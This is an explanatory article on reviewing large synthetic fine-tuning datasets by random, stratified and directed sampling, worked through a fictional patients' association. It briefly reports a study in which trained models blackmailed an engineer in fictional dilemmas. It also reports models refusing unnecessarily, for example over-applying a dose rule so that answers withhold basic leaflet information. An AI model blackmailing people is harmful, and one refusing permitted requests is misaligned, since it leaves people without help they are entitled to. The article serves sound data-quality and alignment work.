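# How communities can review large synthetic training datasets by sampling

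## From a few rules to thousands of examples: what there is to review

A language model learns how to behave partly from examples. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of answering people. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, called fine-tuning data. Each example is usually a user's message with an answer for the model to imitate, or two answers to the same message with one marked as better.

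People used to write most of these items by hand, but language models now write many of them. Amplification means using a language model to turn a few rules or seed examples into a much larger training set. Each generated item is called a synthetic example.

Amplification lets a community, such as a union or a patients' group, write down how a model should behave and have a machine generate thousands of training examples from those rules. But the model learns from the examples, and the community has agreed only on the rules. Nobody has time to read every example, so the community has to decide which ones to read, how to judge them, and when to send the whole set back.

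### A patients' association with 12,000 examples

In an invented example that later calculations also use, a patients' association for people with a long-term illness writes 24 rules for a model that will answer its members' questions. A model generates 500 examples for each rule, 12,000 in all. If a reader needs 45 seconds per example, reading them all once takes 150 hours, close to four working weeks for one person. Members will disagree about some examples, so the association might want three readers for each, which would take 450 hours. The 45 seconds is probably an underestimate, since a reader has to keep 24 rules in mind and much of the generated text reads alike.

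Suppose one of the rules is "Never tell a member to change a dose; say who can." Amplification then runs roughly like this:

1. The model lists scenarios in which the rule would matter: a missed tablet, a side effect just before a holiday, a parent asking for a teenager.
2. For each scenario it writes the message that a member might send.
3. It writes an answer with the rule in view, and often rewrites that answer in a second pass.
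4. Programs delete duplicates and malformed items, and a model scores the rest against the rules and discards the low scorers.
5. The surviving items form the final set, which goes to training.

The association wrote the input to step 1. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the next thing it meets is the trained model.

### Self-Instruct and what came after

The historical model for this procedure is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which started from 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates had written, each with one instruction and one worked instance. In every round, they showed GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, eight instructions from the pool (six by people, two by the model) and had it produce more. GPT-3 then generated inputs and outputs for the new instructions. A new instruction entered the pool only if its overlap in wording with every existing one was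 below a set threshold. Further filters removed exact duplicates, tasks about images, and outputs that just repeated the input. The 175 tasks became 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances.

One of the paper's authors then checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three held in 54%, so nearly half of the sampled items had at least one fault after filtering. The filters could detect repetition and broken text, but not wrong answers.

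Wang and colleagues trained on the data anyway, reasoning that most faulty items still had the correct format or were partly correct. GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. That gain makes the errors acceptable to a developer who wants a model to follow instructions in general. The errors look much more serious for the patients' association, because a partly correct answer about a dose may be what the rule exists to prevent.

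Developers now often start from a written statement of principles. Anthropic reports that its Claude models use the company's constitution, a long document on how Claude should behave, to create many kinds of synthetic training data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the common pattern as splitting one specification into explicit values, generating many varied documents for each, and then removing duplicates and poor items.

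The pipelines also have more stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical problems. The pipeline split the constitution into sections, generated scenarios, drafted the user's message, improved the draft, generated an answer, and had Claude rewrite that answer with the relevant section in view. The researchers then left out stages and measured how often the trained model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer. The rate was about 1% with every stage in place, 2% without the improvement of the user's message (a difference within the margin of error), and 19% without the final rewriting. This is one dataset and one family of tests, but it suggests that a community should read the final text, because an answer that reviewers approved as a draft may differ a lot from the one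 that goes into training.

Filtering has become heavier as well. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's tool for generating data, in which programs and AI judges (language models that rate examples) remove weak items. One project, on database queries, generated 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500. At that rate, the association's 12,000 examples would be what remained of about 37,000, and its members would never see the other 25,000. (The ratio doesn't predict what would happen with health advice, where programs can verify much less.) The discarded items matter because filtering depends on an interpretation of the rules, which members may not share. If an AI judge removes blunt answers that members would have liked, the final set contains no trace of them. NVIDIA's tool keeps rejected records along with the checks they failed, so a community could ask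 to read some.

Newer data seems to contain fewer plainly broken items. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), which generates office-style tasks from real source material, includes a manual audit of 100 examples that had passed filtering. In 86 of them, the question fully matched the workflow it came from. The other 14 were on topic, but some left out a requested document or an important cross-check, and some used a simple calculation instead of the causal analysis the task needed. The two audits used different criteria, so the difference between 54% and 86% doesn't measure progress. In a 45-second review, an example that looks right but leaves something out is harder to catch than a garbled one.

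InstructLab, which Red Hat and IBM Research support, comes fairly close to amplification by a community. Contributors write question-and-answer pairs and file them in a shared taxonomy, a model expands them into hundreds or thousands more, and a model rates the results on a three-point scale. But the contributors supply knowledge and skills, while the association supplies rules of conduct, and the refinement step that Red Hat describes is automated. No published project appears to have combined community-written rules, large-scale generation and sampled review by the same community. The evidence therefore comes from related cases in which developers check their own data, professionals judge generated text, and researchers test how models apply written principles.

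### How a rule goes wrong in expansion

A defect is an example that the community's review procedure judges to break or misstate its rules. Some defects are one-off errors, but the more worrying ones arise when the rule itself changes as it is turned into examples.

The model may misinterpret the rule. Suppose the association writes "Treat members as the experts on their own bodies", meaning that the model should accept what people report about their symptoms. A model could as easily generate answers that endorse every self-diagnosis. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three AI judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is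 chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. Zhang and colleagues had built the scenarios to set values against each other, so agreement on ordinary examples is presumably higher. But a one-line rule gives a model far less guidance than the Model Spec, which is long and includes worked examples. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this range of readings as normal. It keeps the text of a rule fixed and prompts judge models with 12 interpretive strategies to simulate a range of reasonable interpreters. A misreading at the start can affect all 500 examples for a rule, which makes it serious but also fairly easy to find.

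Models can also apply a rule more broadly than intended. "Never tell a member to change a dose" can produce answers that refuse even to repeat what the package leaflet says about a missed tablet. When Zhang and colleagues compared two Claude models on sensitive topics, they found numerous unnecessary refusals. This shows how models answer and is only indirect evidence about training data, but models of this sort write the data. Seed examples can also have too much influence. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) includes a practitioner's account of trying to generate test data on social and cultural identities and getting only responses about tacos, because one example that happened to mention Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. Excess caution is harder to spot than an error like this,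 because each refusal, read alone, seems to follow the rule correctly.

When two rules conflict, an example generated under one can ignore the other. Suppose the association has written both "Do not frighten people" and "Say plainly when a symptom needs same-day care". Under the first rule, a message about new chest pain may get a soothing answer that conveys no urgency. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar illustration with three principles: be accurate, refer to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Depending on how these are ranked, the preferred reply to a tired user ranges from a list of possible diseases to a cheerful assurance of good health. The paper also points out that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training on written principles, drew one principle at a time for each comparison, which left the principles'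 order of priority open.

Some current pipelines have a related weakness. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the model sees only the relevant section of the constitution when it generates or rewrites a response. It sees the full text when scoring responses and could catch a neglected principle then, but the same model does both the generating and the scoring.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that OpenAI handles conflicts by giving each section of its Model Spec an authority level, with principles from a higher level prevailing. The association's list has no such order, and its 24 rules make 276 pairs. Most of those pairs will never conflict, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. Readers therefore need to judge each example against all 24 rules, because an example can pass the rule that produced it, as the soothing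 answer about chest pain does, and still break another.

Finally, the examples may follow the rule and still sound as if an outsider wrote them. The best evidence for this concerns data for testing a chatbot rather than training one. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, generated messages of the kind that social workers in US schools might send to a chatbot. They produced one set from a two-sentence description and three seed examples, and another using a detailed template that social workers had helped to refine. Six social workers each read five examples from both sets, and five of the six preferred those from the template. The set made without the template leaned towards prescribing solutions and changing the child's behaviour, whereas the workers see their job as helping a teacher reflect. It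 also contained nothing about a child's "brainstate", a concept from the workers' shared training that they use all the time.

Six readers is a small sample, but an automatic measure of style missed the workers' strong preference, which is about as direct a case for human readers as the literature offers. The equivalent in the association's data might be answers that refer to "sufferers" who "comply" with treatment. It is unclear whether this counts as a defect, because a strict reviewer could not cite a rule against it unless one of the 24 rules deals with wording.

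### How developers check synthetic data

The fullest account of ordinary practice is still the interview study by Kapania and colleagues. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 19 practitioners who were building generative AI systems and 10 experts in responsible AI, across 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners most commonly checked synthetic data by manual inspection, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One described generating a dataset and scrolling through it to see whether it made sense and followed the instructions. Another looked at examples every few weeks and often found that the model had not followed the prompt. The practitioners admitted that it was hard to keep inspection consistent between colleagues. A few ran small studies with doctors or other specialists. One team relied on the generating model's own confidence score and recognised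 that this was circular.

Practitioners described validation as a constant bottleneck. One reason is that synthetic datasets, which are attractive for their scale, are too large to read by hand. Another is that companies put getting more data quickly ahead of checking it. Many practitioners also struggled to say what good data would be. The association is better placed than most developers here, because it has at least written down its 24 rules.

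The interviews predate the pipelines of 2026. Later evidence, mostly from developers' own papers, suggests that spot-checking has become more orderly but hasn't fundamentally changed much. With NVIDIA's tool, a user generates a small preview, inspects it, and revises the instructions, repeating these steps until satisfied before starting the full run. This falls well short of an acceptance rule, which sets how many defects are too many before anyone reads the data. Machines have also taken on more of the remaining work. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) notes that models often both propose the data and evaluate it.

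The responsible-AI experts were concerned that synthetic data puts a layer between people and the dataset, which undermines their standing to object to its use. Better checking would not remove this problem. People have some standing when a training set contains their own words, and one expert called this link among the most effective routes to participation or redress. Kapania and colleagues ask developers to involve communities but leave open whether to do so while the data is being made or when someone validates it. A community that has written the rules can object on a different ground, that the examples misstate what it wrote, but only if it sees the examples.

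There are four main views on how it should go about reading them:

- The community should read a random sample and reject the whole batch if the defects exceed a number it fixed in advance.
- It should send its few readers to the examples most likely to be wrong, such as those where two rules meet or where a program has raised a flag.
- AI judges should rate every example, and people should spend their time finding out where those judges go wrong.
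- Members should discuss the contested examples together, vote on them, and rewrite the rules that turn out to be unclear.

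## Draw a random sample and accept or reject by a fixed rule

A random sample is the simplest way to support a claim about examples that nobody has read. If each of the association's 12,000 examples has the same chance of selection, reviewers can read a few hundred and calculate limits on the defect rate in the whole set, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Spot-checking may find real faults, but it can't show how common they are.

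The association can also set the threshold before anyone has seen an example. People who have spent months on a dataset will find reasons to count nine defects as six. If members have already voted to reject at nine, that argument comes too late. The vote also protects whoever generated the data from a stricter standard set afterward.

Both advantages are easy to lose. If the developer picks the sample, or a member swaps out an example for being "unrepresentative", the arithmetic no longer applies. Repeated draws do similar damage: a bad set with a one-in-five chance of passing has about an even chance of passing at least once in three tries. So the association should write down in advance how a program will draw the sample, how many examples members will read, how many defects they will tolerate, and what happens if they find more. (It also needs a way to settle whether a disputed example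 is a defect, such as a vote.)

### From telephone parts to vaccination campaigns

The method comes from the Bell System, the American telephone company, which made so many parts that inspecting every one often cost too much. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how few pieces an inspector could examine from each lot (a batch made under the same conditions) while still protecting the customer. In their example, 1% of the pieces in a 1,000-piece lot are normally defective, and the customer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 5% defective. The inspector examines 130 pieces and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. Otherwise the inspector examines the rest.

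Dodge and Romig noticed that customers would rather be promised a limit on the share of delivered lots that are bad. They declined to promise this because that share depends on how often the factory submits bad lots, which nobody reliably knows. For the same reason, if the association's set passes, the association can conclude only that a set with 5% defects would usually have failed, not that the defect rate is probably below 5%.

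During the Second World War, the US military used acceptance sampling on bullets, which an inspector can test only by firing them. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether to accept a lot (a batch of items), not to estimate its quality.

Public-health workers adopted the method in the 1980s as lot quality assurance sampling, with districts or villages in place of boxes of parts. *Monitoring health interventions* (Pezzoli and Kim, 2013) describes its use near the end of a ten-day meningitis vaccination campaign in Niger. On each of the last three days, two surveyors went to the health area with the lowest reported coverage and planned to check 16 people. They would have rejected the first area if they had found more than four unvaccinated people. In all three areas they stopped early,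 because the first 12 to 14 people were all vaccinated and the remaining few could not change the decision. A rejection would have sent vaccinators back into that area while the teams and supplies were still there.

A sample of sixteen people is too small to estimate coverage precisely. The rule for the first area separated 80% coverage from 50%, but left a wide range of uncertainty between them. This was enough to decide where to send people the next morning, though Pezzoli and Kim say it would be too coarse for judging a finished campaign.

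Local accept-or-reject decisions can reveal problems that administrative records miss. Larik, Kakar and colleagues (2026), in *Contributing factors to declining vaccination campaign quality and resurgence of polio cases*, studied four districts in Pakistan. After each polio campaign, surveyors visited at least six clusters of households and checked one child's finger for the vaccinators' ink mark in each of ten homes per cluster. In Killa Abdullah, one of the districts, the share of lots that passed fell from 94% in 2020 to 33% in 2023, while administrative records put average coverage above 95% in nearly every year. Polio returned to the four districts in 2024 with 14 cases, half of them in Killa Abdullah. Larik and colleagues think the decline in campaign quality probably contributed.

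### An acceptance rule for 12,000 examples

To design an acceptance rule, the association has to choose four numbers:

- The acceptable defect rate, $p_a$, is one at which it would want the set to pass.
- The unacceptable defect rate, $p_r$, is one at which it would want the set to fail.
- The producer's risk, $\alpha$, is the chance of rejecting a set whose defect rate is exactly $p_a$.
- The consumer's risk, $\beta$, is the chance of accepting a set whose defect rate is exactly $p_r$.

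The producer here is whoever ran the generation, and the consumer is the community. (Pezzoli and Kim use the two Greek letters the other way round, so it is safer to go by the names.)

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, proposed the method for datasets that people have labelled. If members read $n$ examples and tolerate up to $c$ defects, the rule has to satisfy

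$$P(X \le c;\, p_a, n) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \le c;\, p_r, n) \le \beta$$

where $X$ is the number of defects in the sample. Nobody reads the same example twice, so $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution. For a set of $N$ examples, $D$ of them defects,

$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{\binom{D}{k}\binom{N-D}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Suppose the association chooses 2% defects as acceptable, 5% as unacceptable, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. The search starts at $c = 0$ tolerated defects and raises $c$ by one until a sample size meets both risk limits. For each $c$, there is a largest sample at which a set with 2% defects still passes at least 95% of the time, and a smallest sample at which a set with 5% defects passes no more than 20% of the time. With $c = 7$, no sample size works, because it would have to be at most 201 and at least 203. With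 $c = 8$, a sample of 226 meets both limits. Members read 226 examples and reject the set if they find nine or more defects. This takes just under three hours, compared with 150 hours for the whole set.

Those risks may be the wrong way round for patients, because a set with 5% defects would still pass one time in five. In Niger, Pezzoli and Kim deliberately put the smaller risk on the population and the larger one on the vaccination service. If the association does the same, with a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 20%, it needs 234 readings and rejects the set at seven or more defects. The eight extra readings take only six minutes. The main drawback is that good sets fail more often.

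| True defect rate | Chance of passing: 226 readings, up to 8 defects | Chance of passing: 234 readings, up to 6 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 99% |
| 2% | 96% | 81% |
| 3% | 76% | 44% |
| 4% | 45% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 8% | under 1% | under 1% |

If the dataset's true error rate is between 2% and 5%, whether it is accepted depends largely on chance. Klie and colleagues call this range the indifference zone and assume that quality inside it is good enough to accept. A community that would be unhappy with a 4% error rate should therefore set its unacceptable rate lower, which requires reading a larger sample.

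The number of readings needed hardly depends on the size of the set. The association would need about the same 226 readings for 120,000 examples. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had one native speaker of Lombard, a language of northern Italy, read 100 random sentence pairs from a web-scraped Lombard corpus of 8.7 million, and 99% of the sample was unusable. Those 100 readings are enough to put the usable share of the whole corpus below about 6%.

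The calculation depends on drawing examples one at a time. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* points out that standard formulas assume simple random sampling. Surveyors often save on travel by checking several people in each village, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. The association would make the same mistake if it drew 23 scenarios and read ten examples from each. Examples from one scenario are likely to share faults, so the association would learn less from these 230 examples than from 230 drawn separately.

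A more serious assumption is that readers catch every defect. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), which contains the tables Bell's inspectors used and their derivation, makes this assumption. It is reasonable for someone checking a metal part with a gauge, but much less so for someone reading their two-hundredth answer about missed tablets. If members overlook three defects in ten, a set with 5% defects looks like one with 3.5%, and its chance of passing the 226-reading rule rises from 20% to about 60%. No choice of $n$ and $c$ reveals how many defects readers miss. One way to check is to plant some known defects in the sample and count how many the readers catch.

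### Deciding takes less reading than estimating

Many people would rather know the error rate than get an accept-or-reject decision. Klie and colleagues show that a small sample estimates it imprecisely. In a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5%, an estimate from 100 items has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 10%, the margin is about 5.5 points. Doubling the sample to 200 narrows these margins to 2.75 and 3.75 points. They also found that the few projects that report an error rate give no margin of error, and don't justify the sample size when they checked only a subset.

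The closest published case with generated data used estimation. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes 8,090 multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from UK public-health guidance. Experts at the UK Health Security Agency read a random 800 and estimated that 5.5% of the questions were ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% interval from 4.1% to 7.3%. The questions were for testing models, and the readers were specialists rather than a community that had written rules, but the set is close in size to the association's, and 800 readings gave a fairly narrow interval. A set with 5.5% defects would fail the 226-reading rule almost nine times in ten. The agency reported its estimate and published the benchmark, which is reasonable for a test whose users can allow for the error.

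Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can reduce the number of readings by up to half compared with interval estimation. The largest reductions come from plans that let readers stop early, not from the single fixed sample described so far.

In a double plan, members read a first sample and accept the dataset if it has few defects, reject it if it has many, and read a second sample if the count falls in between. One plan that meets the association's original limits uses two samples of 131. Members accept if the first sample has three or fewer defects and reject if it has ten or more. If it has four to nine, they read the second sample and accept if the combined total is nine or fewer. This plan takes about 166 readings on average when the true defect rate is 2%, and about 233 when it is 5%.

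A sequential plan allows a decision after every example. Klie and colleagues build theirs on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well the two defect rates explain the results so far. After $m$ readings with $d$ defects, the running score is

$$d \ln\frac{p_r}{p_a} + (m-d)\ln\frac{1-p_r}{1-p_a}$$

Members accept when the score falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and reject when it rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. With the association's original numbers, 51 clean readings in a row are enough to accept, and each defect postpones acceptance by about 30 readings. Members reject if a fourth defect appears within the first 32 readings. Wald's approximations give an average of roughly 110 readings for a set with 2% defects and 150 for one in the indifference zone. The test can run long in that zone, and Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the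 single sample and applying that sample's limit.

A sequential plan may not save volunteers enough time to be worth the trouble. It needs a running count, so several people can't easily read in parallel, and a disputed example holds up everyone until someone settles it. *Harold F. Dodge*, a profile by the American Society for Quality, recounts that factory staff refused to compute standard deviations, so Dodge's group gave them a simpler measure, then moved from samples of four to samples of five because dividing by five is easier. His advice was "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!" A single sample of 226 takes at most an hour and a half longer than the alternatives, and it leaves more examples to learn from.

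Reporting only a pass or fail also discards information. *Interpreting results of cluster surveys in emergency settings* criticises the accept-or-reject test in nutrition surveys because it can call for intervention where none is needed, and suggests reporting the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold. The association can apply its rule and still publish an interval for the defect rate, which makes members less likely to take a pass as proof that the rate is low. If members find eight defects in a sample of 226, the set passes, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 7%.

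### What volunteers found in 100 random lines

The best-known volunteer audit of language data predates the current pipelines and covers text scraped from the web. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers from the language-technology research community to check 205 single-language corpora from five public datasets. For each corpus, a volunteer labelled a random sample of 100 lines, or fewer if the corpus was smaller. Fifteen of the samples had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were usable. Labelling a sample took under two minutes for clean English and up to two hours when a volunteer had to work out an unfamiliar language with dictionaries and web searches.

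A hundred lines revealed a lot here because the faults were so obvious. Whole corpora were in the wrong language or contained no language at all, and even people who didn't speak the language could often tell. When Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat part of the work on one dataset, the non-speakers' verdicts of correct or incorrect matched the speakers' on 79% of lines. An association reviewing well-formed medical answers can't expect the defects to be as obvious. The audit is good evidence that small random samples find large failures that developers have missed, but weak evidence that they find subtle ones.

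Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, used the same approach for recorded speech and found faults closer to the association's concerns. Native speakers of about 40 languages volunteered to review 100 random items from each language's part of three datasets. A program could have measured some of the problems, such as very short recordings, but others needed someone who knew how people use the language. In one dataset, the text in the part labelled Cantonese was in Standard Written Chinese, a formal register based largely on Mandarin. A classifier run over all 3,120 sentences identified none of them as written Cantonese. Even if every sentence were good Chinese, the text would not suit anyone who wanted a system that writes Cantonese as people speak it.

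### A good average can hide a failed rule

Kreutzer and colleagues also explain why nobody had reported most of these failures. In mC4, one of the five datasets, 93% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, and 72% when they were weighted equally. More than 63% of mC4's lines come from its eight largest languages, each with nearly error-free text, so anyone who sampled the dataset as a whole would have found few errors.

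The same thing can happen with the association's rules, even though each has the same number of examples. Suppose the model misread the rule about doses, so 250 of that rule's 500 examples are defects, and the examples for the other 23 rules have none. The defect rate for the whole set is 2.1%, and the 226-reading acceptance rule passes the set about 95% of the time.

Stratified sampling deals with this by drawing separately from each part of the dataset, here from each rule's 500 examples. Under proportional allocation, a stratum with $N_h$ of the $N$ examples gets the same share of the $n$ readings:

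$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h}{N}$$

Dodge and Romig recommended this for lots that might vary in quality from one part to another. For the association, it means nine or ten readings per rule. About half of those from the dose rule would be defects, which anyone tallying the results by rule would notice. But nine readings are too few to reliably detect lower defect rates. If a rule had 10% defects, readers would find none about 40% of the time.

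Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more readings to strata whose results are harder to predict:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

where $p_h$ is the expected defect rate in stratum $h$. If the association expects 10% defects in four difficult rules and 1% in the other twenty, 240 readings divide into about 23 for each difficult rule and seven or eight for each of the rest. Someone then has to weight each rule's result by its size, $\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\hat p_h$, because the raw count would exaggerate the overall rate.

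If the guesses are about right, this allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate for a given amount of reading, but that is probably not what the association most needs. The allocation takes readings away from the rules that everyone thinks are safe, where a misreading would come as a surprise. If the aim is to catch a failed rule, each rule needs its own test.

A strict test is to read 59 random examples per rule and require all of them to be clean. If 5% of a rule's examples were defective, all 59 would be clean less than 5% of the time, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. A clean result shows, with 95% confidence, that the rule's defect rate is below about 5%. (With only 500 examples per rule, the exact requirement is 56.) Testing 24 rules this way takes 1,416 readings, or nearly 18 hours.

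Good rules often fail this test. A rule with a 1% defect rate has a 45% chance of producing at least one defect in 59 readings. If all 24 rules were that good, the association would send back about 11 of them, even though the set's defect rate would be half what it had called acceptable. Dodge and Romig met the same problem in their factories. For lots of 1,000 with a tolerance of 3%, examining 75 pieces and allowing no defects protects the customer as well as examining 170 and allowing two. But the smaller sample fails 29% of lots of normal quality, against 4% for the larger one. Counting the full inspection of failed lots, the smaller sample requires an average of 340 inspections per lot and the larger one 205.

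Allowing one defect in 93 readings per rule roughly halves the false alarms and requires 2,232 readings in total. The association could instead set a less demanding standard, as the surveyors in Niger did. With 16 readings per rule and one tolerated defect, it would need only 384 readings.

| Readings per rule | Defects allowed | Total readings | Hours | Chance that a rule with 1% defects fails | Chance that a rule with 5% passes | Chance that a rule with 25% passes |
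|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 384 | 4.8 | 1% | 81% | 6% |
| 59 | 0 | 1,416 | 17.7 | 45% | 5% | almost none |
| 93 | 1 | 2,232 | 27.9 | 24% | 5% | almost none |

The 16-reading test is nearly useless for telling a 1% error rate from a 5% one, but it has a 94% chance of catching a rule when a quarter of its examples are wrong. It is therefore well suited to finding misread rules, which tend to have a large share of bad examples. It looks like the best first pass for a group with five or six hours. The 384 readings also give a decent estimate of the overall error rate.

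### After a rejection

In Dodge and Romig's procedure, a failed lot goes to full inspection, and someone corrects or replaces every defective piece. If the association did this with every failed batch over a long series, the average defect rate in what it let through would be

$$p \cdot P(X \le c;\, p, n) \cdot \frac{N-n}{N}$$

Under the 226-reading rule, this never exceeds about 2.2%, however bad the generation, because the worst batches almost always fail and are then corrected. The guarantee is attractive, but it applies to a long-run average, and the association lacks the resources to read even one failed set in full.

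Testing each rule separately reduces the work after a rejection, because the association only has to deal with the rule that failed. Reading all 500 examples for one rule takes a little over six hours, and makes most sense for a small stratum where each error matters. Scattered, unrelated errors suggest careless generation, so regenerating that stratum with better filtering may be enough. If most of the defects are the same mistake, the model has probably misread the rule, and regenerating the examples will repeat it. The members then need to rewrite the rule or add worked examples before anyone generates more.

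If nine of 226 sampled examples are defects, the unread part of the set probably contains several hundred more, so deleting only the nine that members found does not fix the set. Any new examples also need a new random sample, with the same threshold unless the association has openly voted to change it.

In Bell's factories, Dodge and Romig expected the cost of inspecting failed lots to push the producer to fix whatever had gone wrong. With amplification, that incentive is weaker because a developer can cheaply regenerate 500 examples, while members must spend more unpaid time reading a fresh sample. The acceptance rule could require the developer to explain what they changed before members read again.

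### Rare faults

Random sampling is poor at finding rare but serious faults. Suppose one example in a thousand tells a member to double a dose, which makes 12 in the whole set. A sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, members would have to read about 2,650 examples, which would take 33 hours. As a rule of thumb, members who find no defects in $n$ randomly chosen examples can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about $3/n$. Finding none in 300 therefore rules out rates above about 1% at that confidence, but gives almost no evidence about whether one example in a thousand is faulty.

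Dodge and Romig wrote that sampling may not be suitable for characteristics vital to how a product works where full inspection is feasible. The association can inspect all the answers written for the dose rule in about six hours. But dangerous advice about doses can also appear in answers written for other rules, such as those about holidays or side effects, and to find it without reading everything, someone has to work out where to look.

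## Send reviewers to the examples most likely to be wrong

Members who read examples at random spend most of their time on ones with nothing wrong. If 2.9% of the association's set are defects, about 291 of 300 random examples will be fine. In directed reading, models and programs first scan all 12,000 examples and flag the doubtful ones for human reading, and members spend their few hours on those.

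Suppose 1,200 of 12,000 examples are flagged, and 20% of the flagged examples are defective, compared with only 1% of the rest. Members who read 300 flagged examples will find about 60 defects. If they spent the same three and three-quarter hours reading 300 examples chosen at random from the full dataset, they would find about nine. Having 60 defects to compare also makes it much easier to see which faults recur and which rule the model keeps getting wrong.

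Directed reading can help even more with rare faults, provided the flags catch some of them. In the earlier calculation, 12 answers told a member to double a dose, and 300 random readings had a 26% chance of including at least one. If the flags cover eight of the 12, 300 readings from the flagged group have a 90% chance of including at least one. If the flags cover none, the chance is zero.

### How programs pick out doubtful examples

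One approach is to have several models answer the same message and flag the messages on which their answers differ most. Zhang and colleagues did this with 12 models in their study of OpenAI's Model Spec. For each of the two values that a scenario set against each other, a model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then placed the 12 answers on it. The disagreement score for a scenario $x$ is

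$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$'s answer on value $v$, and SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Suppose half the models tell a member with chest pain to get care today and score 5 on urgency, while the other half soothe and score 1. The standard deviation is 2, so a program would flag the example.

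They then had AI judges compare the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. At least one of the five fell short in 24% of random scenarios, and in 82% of those where the five disagreed strongly. Some of that increase is automatic, because a wide spread of answers is more likely to include a bad one. Stronger evidence is that all five fell short in 5.1% of the high-disagreement scenarios, against 1.1% of the random ones. Zhang and colleagues trace these cases to contradictions and ambiguities in the Model Spec. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* offers similar evidence. For two of 56 rules, its panel of judge models disagreed in more than 85% of scenarios, and one of those two rules asks for answers that show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". If one of the association's rules draws many flags, members should probably rewrite it before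 they read many more of its examples.

A program can also flag examples where two or more rules apply, by having a model read each message and list which of the 24 rules bear on it. This is meant to catch faults like the soothing answer about chest pain, which followed one rule and broke another. The evidence for this method is thin, though. Zhang and colleagues built all their scenarios from pairs of values, so their figures don't show how much more often such conflicts go wrong than ordinary questions do.

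One way to choose examples for human review is to flag those where an AI judge has low confidence. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked a model to label each text and state the probability that its label was right. As human labels came in, they trained a predictor of the model's error from its stated confidence. They made each text's chance of being read by a person proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, so people read more of the texts that the model was unsure about. In studies of politeness, stance and political bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25%. The method worked partly because the model was more accurate when it stated higher confidence. The association would have to check whether this is also true for its own rules.

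A model's high confidence can help reviewers find errors when it contradicts an existing label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models, each with four prompts, to check four datasets that label whether a text is consistent with its source. The models' averaged probabilities disagreed with between 18% and 39% of the original labels. Two experts then reread every disputed example without seeing either label. The original label was wrong in 28% to 62% of the disputes, depending on the dataset, and in over two-thirds of those where the models were more than 95% confident. Each of the association's examples is implicitly labeled as following the rules, so reviewers would look for examples that a judge model rates, with high confidence, as breaking them. The generation pipeline may already have discarded most such examples, in which case a judge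 from a different developer would be more useful.

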